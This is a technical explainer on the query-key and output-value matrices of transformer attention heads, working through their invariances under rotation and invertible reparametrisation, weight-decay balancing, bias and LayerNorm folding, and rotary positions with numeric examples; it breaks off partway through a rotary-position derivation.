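# The query-key product in attention heads: rotation invariance, low-rank structure and what they reveal

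## What an attention head computes

An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from one position in a text to another. Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. Such a model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), and revises these vectors layer by layer to predict the next token. Some layers, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, process each position separately, while attention layers connect positions using several heads that work in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation.

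A head computes how strongly one position attends to another by taking the dot product of two short vectors, a query and a key. Two learned matrices produce the queries and keys. These matrices affect the result only through their product, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into understandable parts, often study that product directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the dot product is a single number and hides how the two tokens interacted to produce it. The product of the two matrices has structure that an analyst can break into parts.

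GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers have studied more than most, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all.

### From the residual stream and back

The model keeps one vector for each token position and updates it at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector the model stores for that token. Each layer reads from it and adds its own output back, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the sum of all earlier layers' outputs. It has d_model components, which is 768 in GPT-2 small. Below, x_i denotes the vector at position i.

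A head begins by shortening these vectors. It multiplies each x_i by three learned matrices, which in GPT-2 small have 64 rows and 768 columns:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

The results are the query, the key and the value at position i, and their length, 64, is d_head. For each pair of positions the head then multiplies the query at i and the key at j entry by entry and adds up the products. This dot product, q_i^T k_j, is the attention score. (The superscript T, for transpose, turns a column into a row, or swaps a matrix's rows and columns.)

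Next the head divides every score by the square root of d_head, here √64 = 8. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance d_head. With 64 entries, a typical unscaled score would be about 8 in size. They suspected that large scores would push the next step, the softmax, into a region where gradients, the signals used in training, become extremely small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same danger as a nearly all-or-nothing choice of token early in training.

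A model that predicts the next token must not use tokens that come later, so a causal mask sets the score to minus infinity wherever j is greater than i. The softmax turns the remaining scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

A_ij = exp(q_i^T k_j / √d_head) / (the sum of exp(q_i^T k_m / √d_head) over all m ≤ i)

For each attending position i, the weights add up to 1, and positions after i get a weight of 0. The weights form a matrix, the attention pattern A, with one row per attending position and zeros above the diagonal.

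The head then averages the values with these weights, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. It multiplies the average by a fourth matrix, W_O, which has 768 rows and 64 columns, to bring it from length 64 back to the full 768. The model adds the result, W_O r_i, to the residual stream at position i.

An attention head with d_model = 2 and d_head = 1 is small enough to compute by hand. In this example, W_Q = [1 2], W_K = [1 1], W_V = [0 1], and W_O is the column (1, 2). The text has two tokens, with residual vectors x_1 = (1, 1) and x_2 = (1, 0). The query at position 2 is 1 and the two keys are 2 and 1, so the scores are 2 and 1. Dividing them by √d_head = √1 leaves them unchanged, and the softmax gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The values are 1 and 0, so their weighted average is 0.73, and the head adds 0.73 × (1, 2) = (0.73, 1.46) to x_2.

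### Why heads in a layer are independent

Vaswani and colleagues describe the end of this process differently. They stack the averages r from all the heads of a layer into one long vector and multiply it by a single large output matrix, which makes it look as if that matrix blended the heads together. Elhage and colleagues show that it does no such thing. Cut the large matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head. When a matrix multiplies a stacked vector, each block of columns meets only its own piece of the stack, so

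[W_O^1  W_O^2  …  W_O^12] · (r^1 stacked on r^2 … on r^12) = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + … + W_O^12 r^12

where the superscript numbers the head. In GPT-2 small a matrix of 768 by 768 falls into twelve blocks of 768 by 64. Programmers prefer the stacked version because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones, but the output is the same. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, accordingly write an attention layer's output as a plain sum over heads, which lets them study or knock out one head at a time. Heads in the same layer never receive each other's output. A head can affect another only in a later layer, through what it has added to the residual stream.

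### Two matrices in place of four

Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives

q_i^T k_j = (W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j = x_i^T W_QK x_j

with W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. The same substitution on the output side gives

W_O r_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

with W_OV = W_O W_V. The query-key matrix W_QK takes two residual-stream vectors straight to their score and so determines where the head attends. The output-value matrix W_OV determines what the head moves: W_OV x_j is what it would add to the stream if it gave position j all of its attention. Queries, keys and values have dropped out of the formulas as intermediate results. In the small head above, W_QK has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and x_2^T W_QK x_1 is again 2.

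Wang and colleagues used this division in their study of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that names Mary and John and then stops at "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Three heads, which they named Name Mover Heads, attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary". To find out what these heads move, the researchers multiplied the residual vector at a name by W_OV, as though the head attended only to that name, and converted the result into token predictions. The name was among the top five predictions in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The heads therefore copy names, but the test does not involve W_QK, so it does not explain why they attend to Mary rather than to John.

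Elhage and colleagues made this description standard in interpretability, though they write that most of the mathematical observations were not new. They describe their contribution as using these observations to reverse-engineer models.

Nobody runs a model in the merged form, which the same paper calls "horribly inefficient". In GPT-2 small, the query and key matrices of one head contain 98,304 numbers in total, while their product contains 589,824, and every score would require a dot product of length 768 instead of 64. McCormick notes in *Patterns and Messages*, a 2025 series of posts, that the merged form would also need more memory. A model generating text stores the keys and values of past tokens for reuse, and the merged versions would be twelve times as long.

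For an analyst, who needs the matrix only once, the merged form has a large advantage because both sides of W_QK are in the space of the residual stream, which all the layers share. A query of 64 numbers, by contrast, has meaning only inside its own head. McCormick compares merged vectors with word embeddings, though he notes that this works only in models that use the same embeddings for input and output, such as GPT-2, and that much of what heads do is not semantic. The documentation page *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* for TransformerLens, an interpretability library, lists QK and OV among a model's ready-made properties.

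The main symbols, with their sizes in GPT-2 small, are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| x_i | residual-stream vector at position i | 768 |
| q_i, k_i, v_i | query, key and value at position i | 64 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | query, key and value matrices | 64 × 768 |
| W_O | one head's output matrix | 768 × 64 |
| A | attention pattern | tokens × tokens |
| W_QK = W_Q^T W_K | query-key matrix | 768 × 768 |
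| W_OV = W_O W_V | output-value matrix | 768 × 768 |

Vectors in these formulas are columns, as in Elhage and colleagues. Vaswani and colleagues, like many later authors, write them as rows, with the matrix on the right, so their query matrix is the transpose of W_Q. In that convention the query-key matrix is written W_Q W_K^T, but it is the same matrix. The output-value matrix, when written entirely for row vectors, is the transpose of W_OV.

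The formulas also omit steps that complicate the expression for the score in real models. These models rescale the residual stream before it enters a head, may add constant terms (biases) to queries and keys, and often rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on position.

### Holding the attention pattern fixed

An attention head as a whole is not linear in the residual vectors, even though its output formula Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j looks linear, since A depends on the same vectors. A function is linear if doubling its input doubles its output and the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of the separate outputs. Doubling x_1 and x_2 in the small head quadruples the scores, to 8 and 4, and shifts the weights to 0.98 and 0.02. The head then writes (1.96, 3.93), whereas a linear function would have given (1.46, 2.92).

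If the attention pattern A stays fixed, the head is exactly linear. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice, recording every attention pattern on the first run and imposing those patterns on the second. If the model has only attention layers and normalisation is ignored, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

With the attention pattern held fixed, an analyst can separate what each source contributes to a head's output. Suppose x_j is the sum of an embedding a and a vector b that an earlier head wrote. Then the head's output from position j is A_ij W_OV a + A_ij W_OV b, where the first term comes from the embedding and the second from the earlier head. This decomposition holds only for one text and its recorded attention pattern. A different b might have changed where the head attended, and explaining that requires W_QK.

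### The linear algebra of W_QK

The score is a bilinear form, which *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) defines as a function of two vectors that is linear in each one separately. Scores therefore split into parts as outputs do, but with one term for each pair of parts from the two vectors. In the original transformer, each input vector is the sum of a token part and a position part, and O'Desky expands the score into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. A bilinear form need not be symmetric. In the small head, x_2 scores 2 against x_1, while x_1 would score 3 against x_2 if the mask allowed it.

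A subspace is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every multiple of its members, such as a line or a plane through the origin. The multiples of (1, −1) form a subspace, and in the small head each has a key of 0, so adding one to a residual vector leaves that vector's key unchanged. In GPT-2 small, many more directions have no effect on a head's key, since the key has 64 numbers and can depend on only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

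The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows or, equivalently, its columns. The rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) point the same way, so the small W_QK has rank 1. A head's W_QK can never have a rank above d_head, because the head computes its scores from query and key vectors of that length. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports a numerical check that the separate weight matrices of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have the full rank of 64. Each W_QK therefore has rank 64 too. Rank counts very weak and strong directions equally, whereas effective rank takes their strength into account. It approaches 1 when a single direction dominates and reaches 64 when all 64 are equally strong.

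An eigenvector of a square matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The small W_QK maps (1, 2) to (3, 6), so (1, 2) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. Eigenvectors are better suited to W_OV than to W_QK, because W_OV maps one residual vector to another, while the two sides of W_QK have different roles.

The singular value decomposition, or SVD, keeps the two sides apart. It writes any matrix as a sum,

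W_QK = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

in which the u's have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the v's likewise, and each σ is a non-negative strength, the singular value, with the largest first. (These v's are unrelated to the values v_i above.) *SVD-Attention* (2026) applies it to each head's query-key matrix, where at most d_head of the singular values can differ from zero. The score then becomes a sum of terms σ (x_i · u)(v · x_j), and a term is large when the attending vector lies along u and the attended one along v. The small head has a single term, with u = (0.45, 0.89), v = (0.71, 0.71) and σ = √10, about 3.16. The eigenvalue was 3, so the two numbers are close here without being the same thing.

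The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for the small W_QK is √(1 + 1 + 4 + 4) = √10. The squared singular values always have the same sum as the squared entries, so a matrix with only one nonzero singular value has a norm equal to that value. The norm measures total strength but not how many directions share it. For example, a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere also has norm √10, but its rank is 2.

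A rotation turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so their dot products stay the same. For example, rotating the plane by 90 degrees takes (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both vectors have length 5. A rotation matrix R satisfies R^T R = I, where I is the identity matrix. Reflections satisfy the same equation, and matrices that satisfy it are called orthogonal.

A matrix is invertible if another matrix can undo its effect. All rotations are invertible, and so are many matrices that change lengths. For example, a matrix that doubles the first entry of every vector can be undone by one that halves it. The small W_QK is not invertible, because it sends (1, −1) to zero and no matrix can recover (1, −1) from zero. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K in the same head changes its queries and keys but leaves W_QK and every score unchanged.

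## Why only the product of query and key matrices matters

Doubling W_Q and halving W_K is one of many changes that leave W_QK, and therefore every attention score, unchanged. For plain attention, without biases or rotary positions, a few lines of algebra are enough to find all of these changes.

A head with d_model = 3 and d_head = 2 is large enough to show each step. Writing a matrix as a list of its rows, let

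W_Q = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 2, 0]]

W_K = [[2, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1]]

W_QK = [[2, 1, 0], [0, 2, 2], [2, 1, 0]]

Each row of W_QK is a weighted sum of the rows of W_K, with weights given by the matching column of W_Q. For example, the second column of W_Q is (0, 2), so the second row of W_QK is 0 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (0, 2, 2). Suppose the text has two tokens with residual vectors x_1 = (1, 0, 1) and x_2 = (0, 1, 1). The query at position 2 is (1, 2), the key at position 1 is (2, 1), and their score is 2 + 2 = 4.

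### Rotating queries and keys together

Applying one rotation R to all of the head's queries and keys amounts to replacing W_Q with R W_Q and W_K with R W_K. Transposing a product reverses its order, so the new query-key matrix is

(R W_Q)^T (R W_K) = W_Q^T R^T R W_K = W_Q^T W_K

because R^T R = I.

A rotation by 90 degrees takes (a, b) to (−b, a). In the example it gives

R W_Q = [[0, −2, 0], [1, 0, 1]]

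R W_K = [[0, −1, −1], [2, 1, 0]]

The second column of R W_Q is (−2, 0), so the second row of the new product is −2 × (0, −1, −1) = (0, 2, 2), as before. The first and third columns are both (0, 1), so the first and third rows are both (2, 1, 0). The query is now (−2, 1) and the key is (−1, 2), and the score is still 4.

### Any invertible matrix, if the keys compensate

The two matrices need not change in the same way. Take any invertible matrix M with d_head rows and columns, multiply W_Q by M, and multiply W_K by the inverse of M's transpose, written M^−T. Then

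(M W_Q)^T (M^−T W_K) = W_Q^T M^T M^−T W_K = W_Q^T W_K

because M^T and M^−T cancel. A rotation is its own inverse transpose, which is why queries and keys could share the same R above.

With M = diag(10, 1), the matrix with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the example becomes

M W_Q = [[10, 0, 10], [0, 2, 0]]

M^−T W_K = [[0.2, 0.1, 0], [0, 1, 1]]

The first row of the product is 10 × (0.2, 0.1, 0) = (2, 1, 0), the second is 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (0, 2, 2), and the third equals the first. The query is now (10, 2) and the key is (0.2, 1), so their score is 2 + 2 = 4. The angle between them has changed, so the cosine similarity of a query and a key depends on M even though their dot product does not.

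Published accounts differ on how large this freedom is. Mohan (2026), in *On a group of invariances in a class of functions*, proves the invariance for every invertible matrix. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, allow only rotations and reflections between queries and keys. The two results are compatible because François and Ravera apply the same matrix S to both sides, which turns the product into W_Q^T S^T S W_K. For full-rank W_Q and W_K, this equals the original only if S^T S = I. Applying diag(10, 1) to both sides of the example would raise the score from 4 to 202. François and Ravera note that a general invertible matrix would need a compensating change elsewhere, and multiplying the keys by M^−T is such a change.

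### No other change preserves the product

Suppose that two pairs of matrices have the same product,

W_Q^T W_K = W_Q'^T W_K'

and that all four matrices have full rank, meaning that their d_head rows are independent. Then exactly one invertible M turns the first pair into the second. The proof needs one fact about a matrix W with independent rows: the small square matrix W W^T is invertible. If W W^T a = 0 for some vector a, then a^T W W^T a, the squared length of W^T a, is also 0. So W^T a is zero. But W^T a is a combination of the rows of W, and independent rows combine to zero only when a = 0.

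1. Multiply both sides of the equation on the right by W_K'^T (W_K' W_K'^T)^−1. The right-hand side reduces to W_Q'^T, and the left-hand side is W_Q^T times a matrix with d_head rows and columns. Calling that matrix M^T gives W_Q' = M W_Q.
2. M is invertible. Otherwise M W_Q would have a rank below d_head, but W_Q' has full rank.
3. Put M W_Q in place of W_Q' in the original equation, which gives W_Q^T W_K = W_Q^T M^T W_K'. Multiplying on the left by (W_Q W_Q^T)^−1 W_Q removes W_Q^T from both sides. What remains is W_K = M^T W_K', or W_K' = M^−T W_K.
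4. Only one M is possible, because W_Q' = M W_Q implies M = W_Q' W_Q^T (W_Q W_Q^T)^−1.

The formula in step 4 gives the M that connects two versions of the same head. In the example, W_Q W_Q^T = diag(2, 4). For the rotated version, W_Q' W_Q^T = [[0, −4], [2, 0]]. Dividing its columns by 2 and 4 gives M = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], which is the rotation by 90 degrees.

The rank condition matters because if the second row of W_K were zero, the second row of W_Q could take any value without affecting the product. Setting that row of W_Q to zero would lower the rank of W_Q, which multiplying by an invertible M cannot do. The heads of GPT-2 small all have full rank, so for them M describes every way to change W_Q and W_K without changing the product. This result about factorising matrices was known long before transformers. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues,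 2024) cites a 1999 article by Piziak and Odell for it.

### Counting the free parameters

M has d_head² entries, and nearly every choice of them gives an invertible matrix. In GPT-2 small, that makes 64² = 4,096 free parameters per head, about 4% of the 98,304 numbers in the head's query and key matrices. The remaining 94,208 is exactly the number of parameters needed to specify a 768-by-768 matrix of rank 64. The counts also match in the small example, where the two matrices hold 12 numbers and M accounts for 4, leaving 8. A 3-by-3 matrix has 9 entries, and limiting its rank to 2 imposes one condition (its determinant must be zero), which also leaves 8.

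Rotations make up slightly less than half of the freedom to change the query and key matrices without changing their product. Every invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection combined with a stretch along perpendicular axes. In 64 dimensions, specifying the rotation takes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 numbers and specifying the stretch takes 2,080.

### The parallel result for values and outputs

The output-value matrix W_OV = W_O W_V has a freedom of its own. For any invertible N with d_head rows and columns, replace W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N^−1. The product becomes

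W_O N^−1 N W_V = W_O W_V

Here the compensating matrix is the plain inverse, because W_O multiplies the values directly instead of entering a dot product with them. The softmax doesn't affect this, because the attention weights depend only on queries and keys. The weighted average of the values N v_j is therefore N times the weighted average of the values v_j, and W_O N^−1 cancels the N. In the one-dimensional head of the previous section, doubling W_V to [0 2] and halving W_O to the column (0.5, 1) leaves the head's output unchanged.

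The proof of the converse also works with W_O in place of W_Q^T and W_V in place of W_K. Each head in GPT-2 small therefore has another 4,096 free parameters in its value and output matrices, and since N does not depend on M, each head has 8,192 in total. The model's 144 heads together have 1,179,648, a little under 1% of its roughly 124 million parameters. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists both freedoms and a third, the order of the heads, which doesn't affect the result because the layer adds their outputs.

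These results save work for anyone comparing heads across models. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) aligned independently trained networks so that intermediate mixtures of their weights would still work. They matched heads by the Frobenius distance between their query-key matrices and between their output-value matrices. These matrices don't depend on M or N, so there was no need to search for an M and an N for each pair of heads. They still had to estimate a rotation of the residual stream, because two training runs may use different axes for it. With these and further alignments, they found straight paths with a low or zero loss barrier between separately trained GPT-2 models.

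### Why the usual name is "rotation"

Researchers often call this freedom rotational, although rotations are only part of it. Training gives a reason for the narrower name. Most language models learn with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In its simplest form it adds a penalty to the training loss,

(λ/2)(‖W_Q‖² + ‖W_K‖²)

where ‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm and λ sets the strength. A rotation turns each column of W_Q and W_K without changing its length, so the penalty stays the same. A general M changes it. In the example the squared entries of the two matrices add up to 13, both before and after the rotation, but M = diag(10, 1) raises the sum to 206.05.

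Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work out which versions of the two matrices remain. They prove that wherever training on the penalised loss can come to rest, the matrices satisfy

W_Q W_Q^T = W_K W_K^T

To see why, consider a matrix close to the identity, M = I + εS, where ε is a tiny number and S is any square matrix. M doesn't change the product, so it doesn't change the model's loss on the data. But it changes the penalty by about λε times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of S(W_Q W_Q^T − W_K W_K^T). At a resting point this change must be zero for every S, so W_Q W_Q^T must equal W_K W_K^T. Kobayashi and colleagues show that two pairs balanced in this way, with the same product, can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

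A balanced pair has the smallest penalty that its product allows: the sum of squares equals twice the sum of the singular values of W_QK. The singular values in the example are √12 and √6, so the minimum is about 11.8. The original pair, at 13, is close to balanced without being so. (The same penalty tends to lower the rank of W_QK, although *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports nearly full rank at the default strength in OLMo-2-1B, an open language model.)

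Kobayashi and colleagues prove that under an idealised form of gradient descent, the gap between the penalty and this minimum shrinks exponentially. In a test with two 5-by-5 matrices, the imbalance vanished at a rate that depended on λ. Real training takes finite steps and usually stops before the weights settle, so trained heads may be only roughly balanced. Comparing W_Q W_Q^T with W_K W_K^T is an easy way to check this before assuming that rotations are the only freedom left. Any balance comes from training, since the head computes the same function for every invertible M, including those that unbalance the weights.

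Rotations can also affect training. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, count 580,608 rotational parameters in GPT-2 small, with 2,016 for each head's queries and keys and another 2,016 for its values and outputs. They studied Energy Conserving Descent, a training method modelled on frictionless motion. They argue that the weights can keep circling through equivalent rotations, much as a spinning body keeps its angular momentum, and that this motion uses energy that would otherwise reduce the loss. To break the symmetry, they added random, untrained biases to the queries and values, which single out a direction in head coordinates. This change made the method competitive with SOAP, an optimiser that uses more memory, at the scale of GPT-2 small.

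### What a head's behaviour leaves open in W_QK

Tran and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, different products cannot give the same behaviour on every possible input. The query-key and output-value matrices must have the full rank that the head size allows, and no two heads in a layer can share the same W_QK. If two such layers give identical outputs for every sequence of vectors of every length, their heads match one to one, and each matching pair differs only by an M and an N.

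The main step in the proof is that heads with different query-key matrices cannot cancel one another on all inputs unless each head always outputs zero. If two layers compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a larger layer whose output is always zero. Every head must therefore have a partner in the other layer with the same W_QK, and the two must also have the same W_OV to cancel completely. The query-key matrices within each layer must be distinct because two heads with the same W_QK always attend alike. Only the sum of their output-value matrices would then affect the result, and that sum could be divided between them in any way.

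The theorem concerns attention without position information. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) find that adding sinusoidal position vectors to the input does not restrict the choice of M, while rotary positions restrict it greatly. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that, even with rotary positions, multiplying the queries by a number and dividing the keys by the same number leaves the attention scores unchanged.

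A trained model does not meet every possible input, and its behaviour on the inputs it does meet leaves W_QK partly undetermined. One reason is the softmax. Write s_ij for the score of position i against position j, and add the same amount c to all the scores of position i. Each exponential in the softmax is then multiplied by the same factor, exp(c/√d_head), which cancels when the softmax divides by the total. Attention weights reveal only differences between scores:

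log(A_ij / A_im) = (s_ij − s_im) / √d_head

If every vector were a possible input, any change to W_QK would change the attention weights for some inputs. Adding a nonzero matrix D to W_QK adds x_i^T D x_j to the score, and the softmax cancels this term only if it is the same for every x_j. The term is zero when x_j = 0, so it would have to be zero for every x_i and x_j, which is possible only if D is zero.

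Residual vectors with a constant component do allow such a change. Both vectors in the example have 1 as their third entry. Elhage and colleagues describe the same arrangement as a way of absorbing biases into the weights, by giving the stream a dimension that is always one. Now change the third column of W_K from (0, 1) to (5, 1), so that

W_K = [[2, 1, 5], [0, 1, 1]]

W_QK = [[2, 1, 5], [0, 2, 2], [2, 1, 5]]

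The keys at positions 1 and 2 move from (2, 1) and (1, 2) to (7, 1) and (6, 2). The scores for the query (1, 2) rise from 4 and 5 to 9 and 10, and the attention weights stay at 0.33 and 0.67. No M transforms the original head into this one, because their query-key products differ. Each constant component of this kind gives the key matrix d_head more free parameters. The query matrix gains none, because adding a fixed vector b to every query adds b · k_j to the score, which generally varies from key to key.

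Because of this shift, a large score does not by itself mean strong attention. In the altered head, a score of 9 gives a weight of only 0.33. Elhage and colleagues warn that query-key entries are not comparable between different queries, and they see no clearly right way to normalise them.

Directions that no input occupies are another source of freedom. Suppose a vector n is perpendicular to every residual vector the head receives. Adding a multiple of n to any row of W_Q or W_K then changes no query and no key. In the example, n = (1, 1, −1) is perpendicular to both x_1 and x_2. Adding 3n to the first row of the original W_K gives

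W_K = [[5, 4, −3], [0, 1, 1]]

and the keys are still (2, 1) and (1, 2). The Frobenius norm of W_QK, however, rises from √18, about 4.2, to √108, about 10.4. Most of the altered matrix's size therefore comes from a direction that these inputs never use. Projecting n out of both sides of the product makes the two versions identical again.

Real models have at least one direction in which heads receive no input. GPT-2 applies a normalisation step called LayerNorm before each attention layer, which Theus and colleagues write as subtracting each vector's mean and then rescaling. The subtraction makes the entries add up to zero, so the vector has no component along (1, 1, …, 1). Other directions are nearly empty. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a large d_model, token embeddings lie mostly within a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions. A head in the first layer,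 which receives nothing from earlier layers, can have large weights in the remaining dimensions with little effect on where it attends. The same caution applies to the distances that Theus and colleagues used to match heads, because these distances fully count differences between two query-key matrices even in directions where neither head receives any input.

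## Writing the product for a real model: biases, normalisation, rotary positions and shared keys

Real models add steps that the formula x_i^T W_QK x_j omits. GPT-2 normalises the residual stream and adds biases. Pythia adds biases and also rotates queries and keys by position, while Gemma-2 rotates them without adding biases. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) works out the score for all three. SmolLM2, TinyLlama and Mistral-7B also rotate queries and keys without adding biases, according to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026). Other designs share keys between heads, normalise queries and keys, or compress the keys. These features affect which matrix an analyst should compute and which changes to W_Q and W_K leave the model's function unchanged.

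### Biases

A head with biases computes q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q and k_j = W_K x_j + b_K. Multiplying out the score gives

s_ij = x_i^T W_QK x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The last two terms don't contain x_j, so they add the same amount to every score of position i, and the softmax cancels them. Without rotary positions, the key bias therefore has no effect. GPT-2 small has 64 key biases per head, or 9,216 in total, and setting them all to zero would leave its output unchanged apart from rounding.

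The query bias does change the attention weights. Its term b_Q^T W_K x_j depends only on the attended token, so it makes the head favour some tokens regardless of which token is attending. In the running example, position 2 attends with weights of 0.33 and 0.67. Adding a query bias of (1, 0) changes its query from (1, 2) to (2, 2), which brings both scores to 6 and makes the weights equal.

Adding the constant dimension that Elhage and colleagues describe turns b_Q and b_K into extra columns of W_Q and W_K. The product gains one row and one column, but its maximum rank stays the same.

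Any change of head coordinates must include the biases. If M multiplies W_Q, it must also multiply b_Q, and M^−T must multiply both W_K and b_K. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) gives this rule for rotations, and *Same Function, Different Gradients* gives it for rescaling by a single number. Without rotary positions, b_K can also take any value without changing the attention weights, just as W_K can map a constant component of the residual stream to any value.

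### Layer normalisation

Before a head in GPT-2 reads a residual vector, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their root mean square. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. With the gains in a vector γ and the biases in a vector β, the head receives

diag(γ) C x_i / n_i + β

where C = I − 11^T/d_model is the matrix that subtracts the mean (1 stands for the vector of ones) and n_i is the root mean square of C x_i. In practice the model adds a tiny constant inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero.

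Everything except n_i can move into the weights, as Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, explain. For column vectors, the new query weights are

W_Q' = W_Q diag(γ) C,  b_Q' = b_Q + W_Q β

and the key weights change in the same way. In practice this means multiplying each column of the matrix by its gain and then subtracting from each row its own mean. If all the gains are 1, the rows of W_K in the running example change from (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) to (1, 0, −1) and (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33).

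Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. In that case only the gains need folding.

For a model like GPT-2, the score is now

s_ij = x_i^T W_Q'^T W_K' x_j / (n_i n_j) + b_Q'^T W_K' x_j / n_j + terms that are the same for every j

The same matrix W_Q'^T W_K' applies throughout the text, with one scale factor for each token. The attending token's factor n_i scales the first term equally for every j, and a larger n_i flattens the preferences this term creates. The factor n_j varies between attended tokens, so it can change which of them receives the highest score.

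These factors also limit how far the score can be split into parts. If x_j is the sum of the outputs of several earlier components, the score is a sum over those components only when n_j is held fixed at its recorded value. Removing a component would also change n_j, just as it might change an attention pattern.

The unfolded product W_Q^T W_K is a poor object to measure because it depends on how training happened to divide strength between the gains and the weights. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, describes this freedom: multiply one gain by a positive number, divide the matching column of every matrix that reads the normalised vector by the same number, and the model computes the same function. The unfolded W_QK changes, but the folded one does not. (If there is a β, its matching entry must be multiplied too.)

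LayerNorm applies the gains after subtracting the mean, so the varying part of a head's input is perpendicular to the vector with entries 1/γ, which points in a different direction from (1, 1, …, 1) when the gains are unequal. Folding also makes this perpendicular direction (1, 1, …, 1) for every head, and C removes it from both sides of the product.

Once the gains are in the weights, the residual stream's coordinates can also be changed without affecting the model's output. Li and Shen show that an orthogonal matrix G can rotate the whole stream if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it changes to match. A head's folded query-key matrix then becomes G W_QK G^T, which has different entries but the same singular values. The same G applies to every layer, whereas each head in a plain attention layer has its own M.

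### Rotary positions

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) divides the d_head coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and treats each pair as a plane. At position i, the model rotates plane p by the angle iθ_p, where θ_p is the plane's frequency. Bento gives the frequencies as powers of a fixed base, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The fastest plane turns by one radian per token, or a full circle about every six tokens, and the slowest planes barely turn over short texts.

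Write R(i) for the matrix that turns every plane by its angle at position i. Rotations in the same plane add their angles, so R(i)^T R(j) = R(j − i). With t = j − i, the score is

(R(i) W_Q x_i)^T (R(j) W_K x_j) = x_i^T W_Q^T R(t) W_K x_j

Rotary positions replace the single query-key matrix with a family of matrices, one for each relative position t. W_QK is the matrix for t = 0, which gives the score of a token attending to itself. In a causal model, where a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, t is zero or negative.

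The freedom shrinks because a change of coordinates must preserve every member of the family. Suppose that M W_Q replaces W_Q and M' W_K replaces W_K. If W_Q and W_K have full rank, they drop out of the condition on both sides, leaving

M^T R(t) M' = R(t) for every t

1. At t = 0 the rotation is the identity, so M' = M^−T, as in a head without rotary positions.
2. Substituting this and multiplying on the right by M^T gives M^T R(t) = R(t) M^T. Transposing both sides gives R(−t) M = M R(−t), because the transpose of a rotation is the rotation in the opposite direction. M must therefore commute with every R(t): applying M before or after the rotation must give the same result.
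3. M cannot mix planes that have different frequencies. In the sum R(t) + R(−t) the sines cancel, and each plane p is simply multiplied by 2 cos(tθ_p). Let B be the 2-by-2 block of M that carries plane r into plane p. Commuting with the sum requires (cos(tθ_p) − cos(tθ_r)) B = 0. Frequencies between 0 and 1 radian have different cosines at t = 1, so B is zero.
4. Within one plane, M has a block [[a, b], [c, d]], which must commute with a rotation that is not a multiple of 180 degrees. Every such rotation is a mixture of the identity and the 90-degree rotation J = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], so the block must commute with J. Comparing the entries of the two products gives a = d and b = −c.

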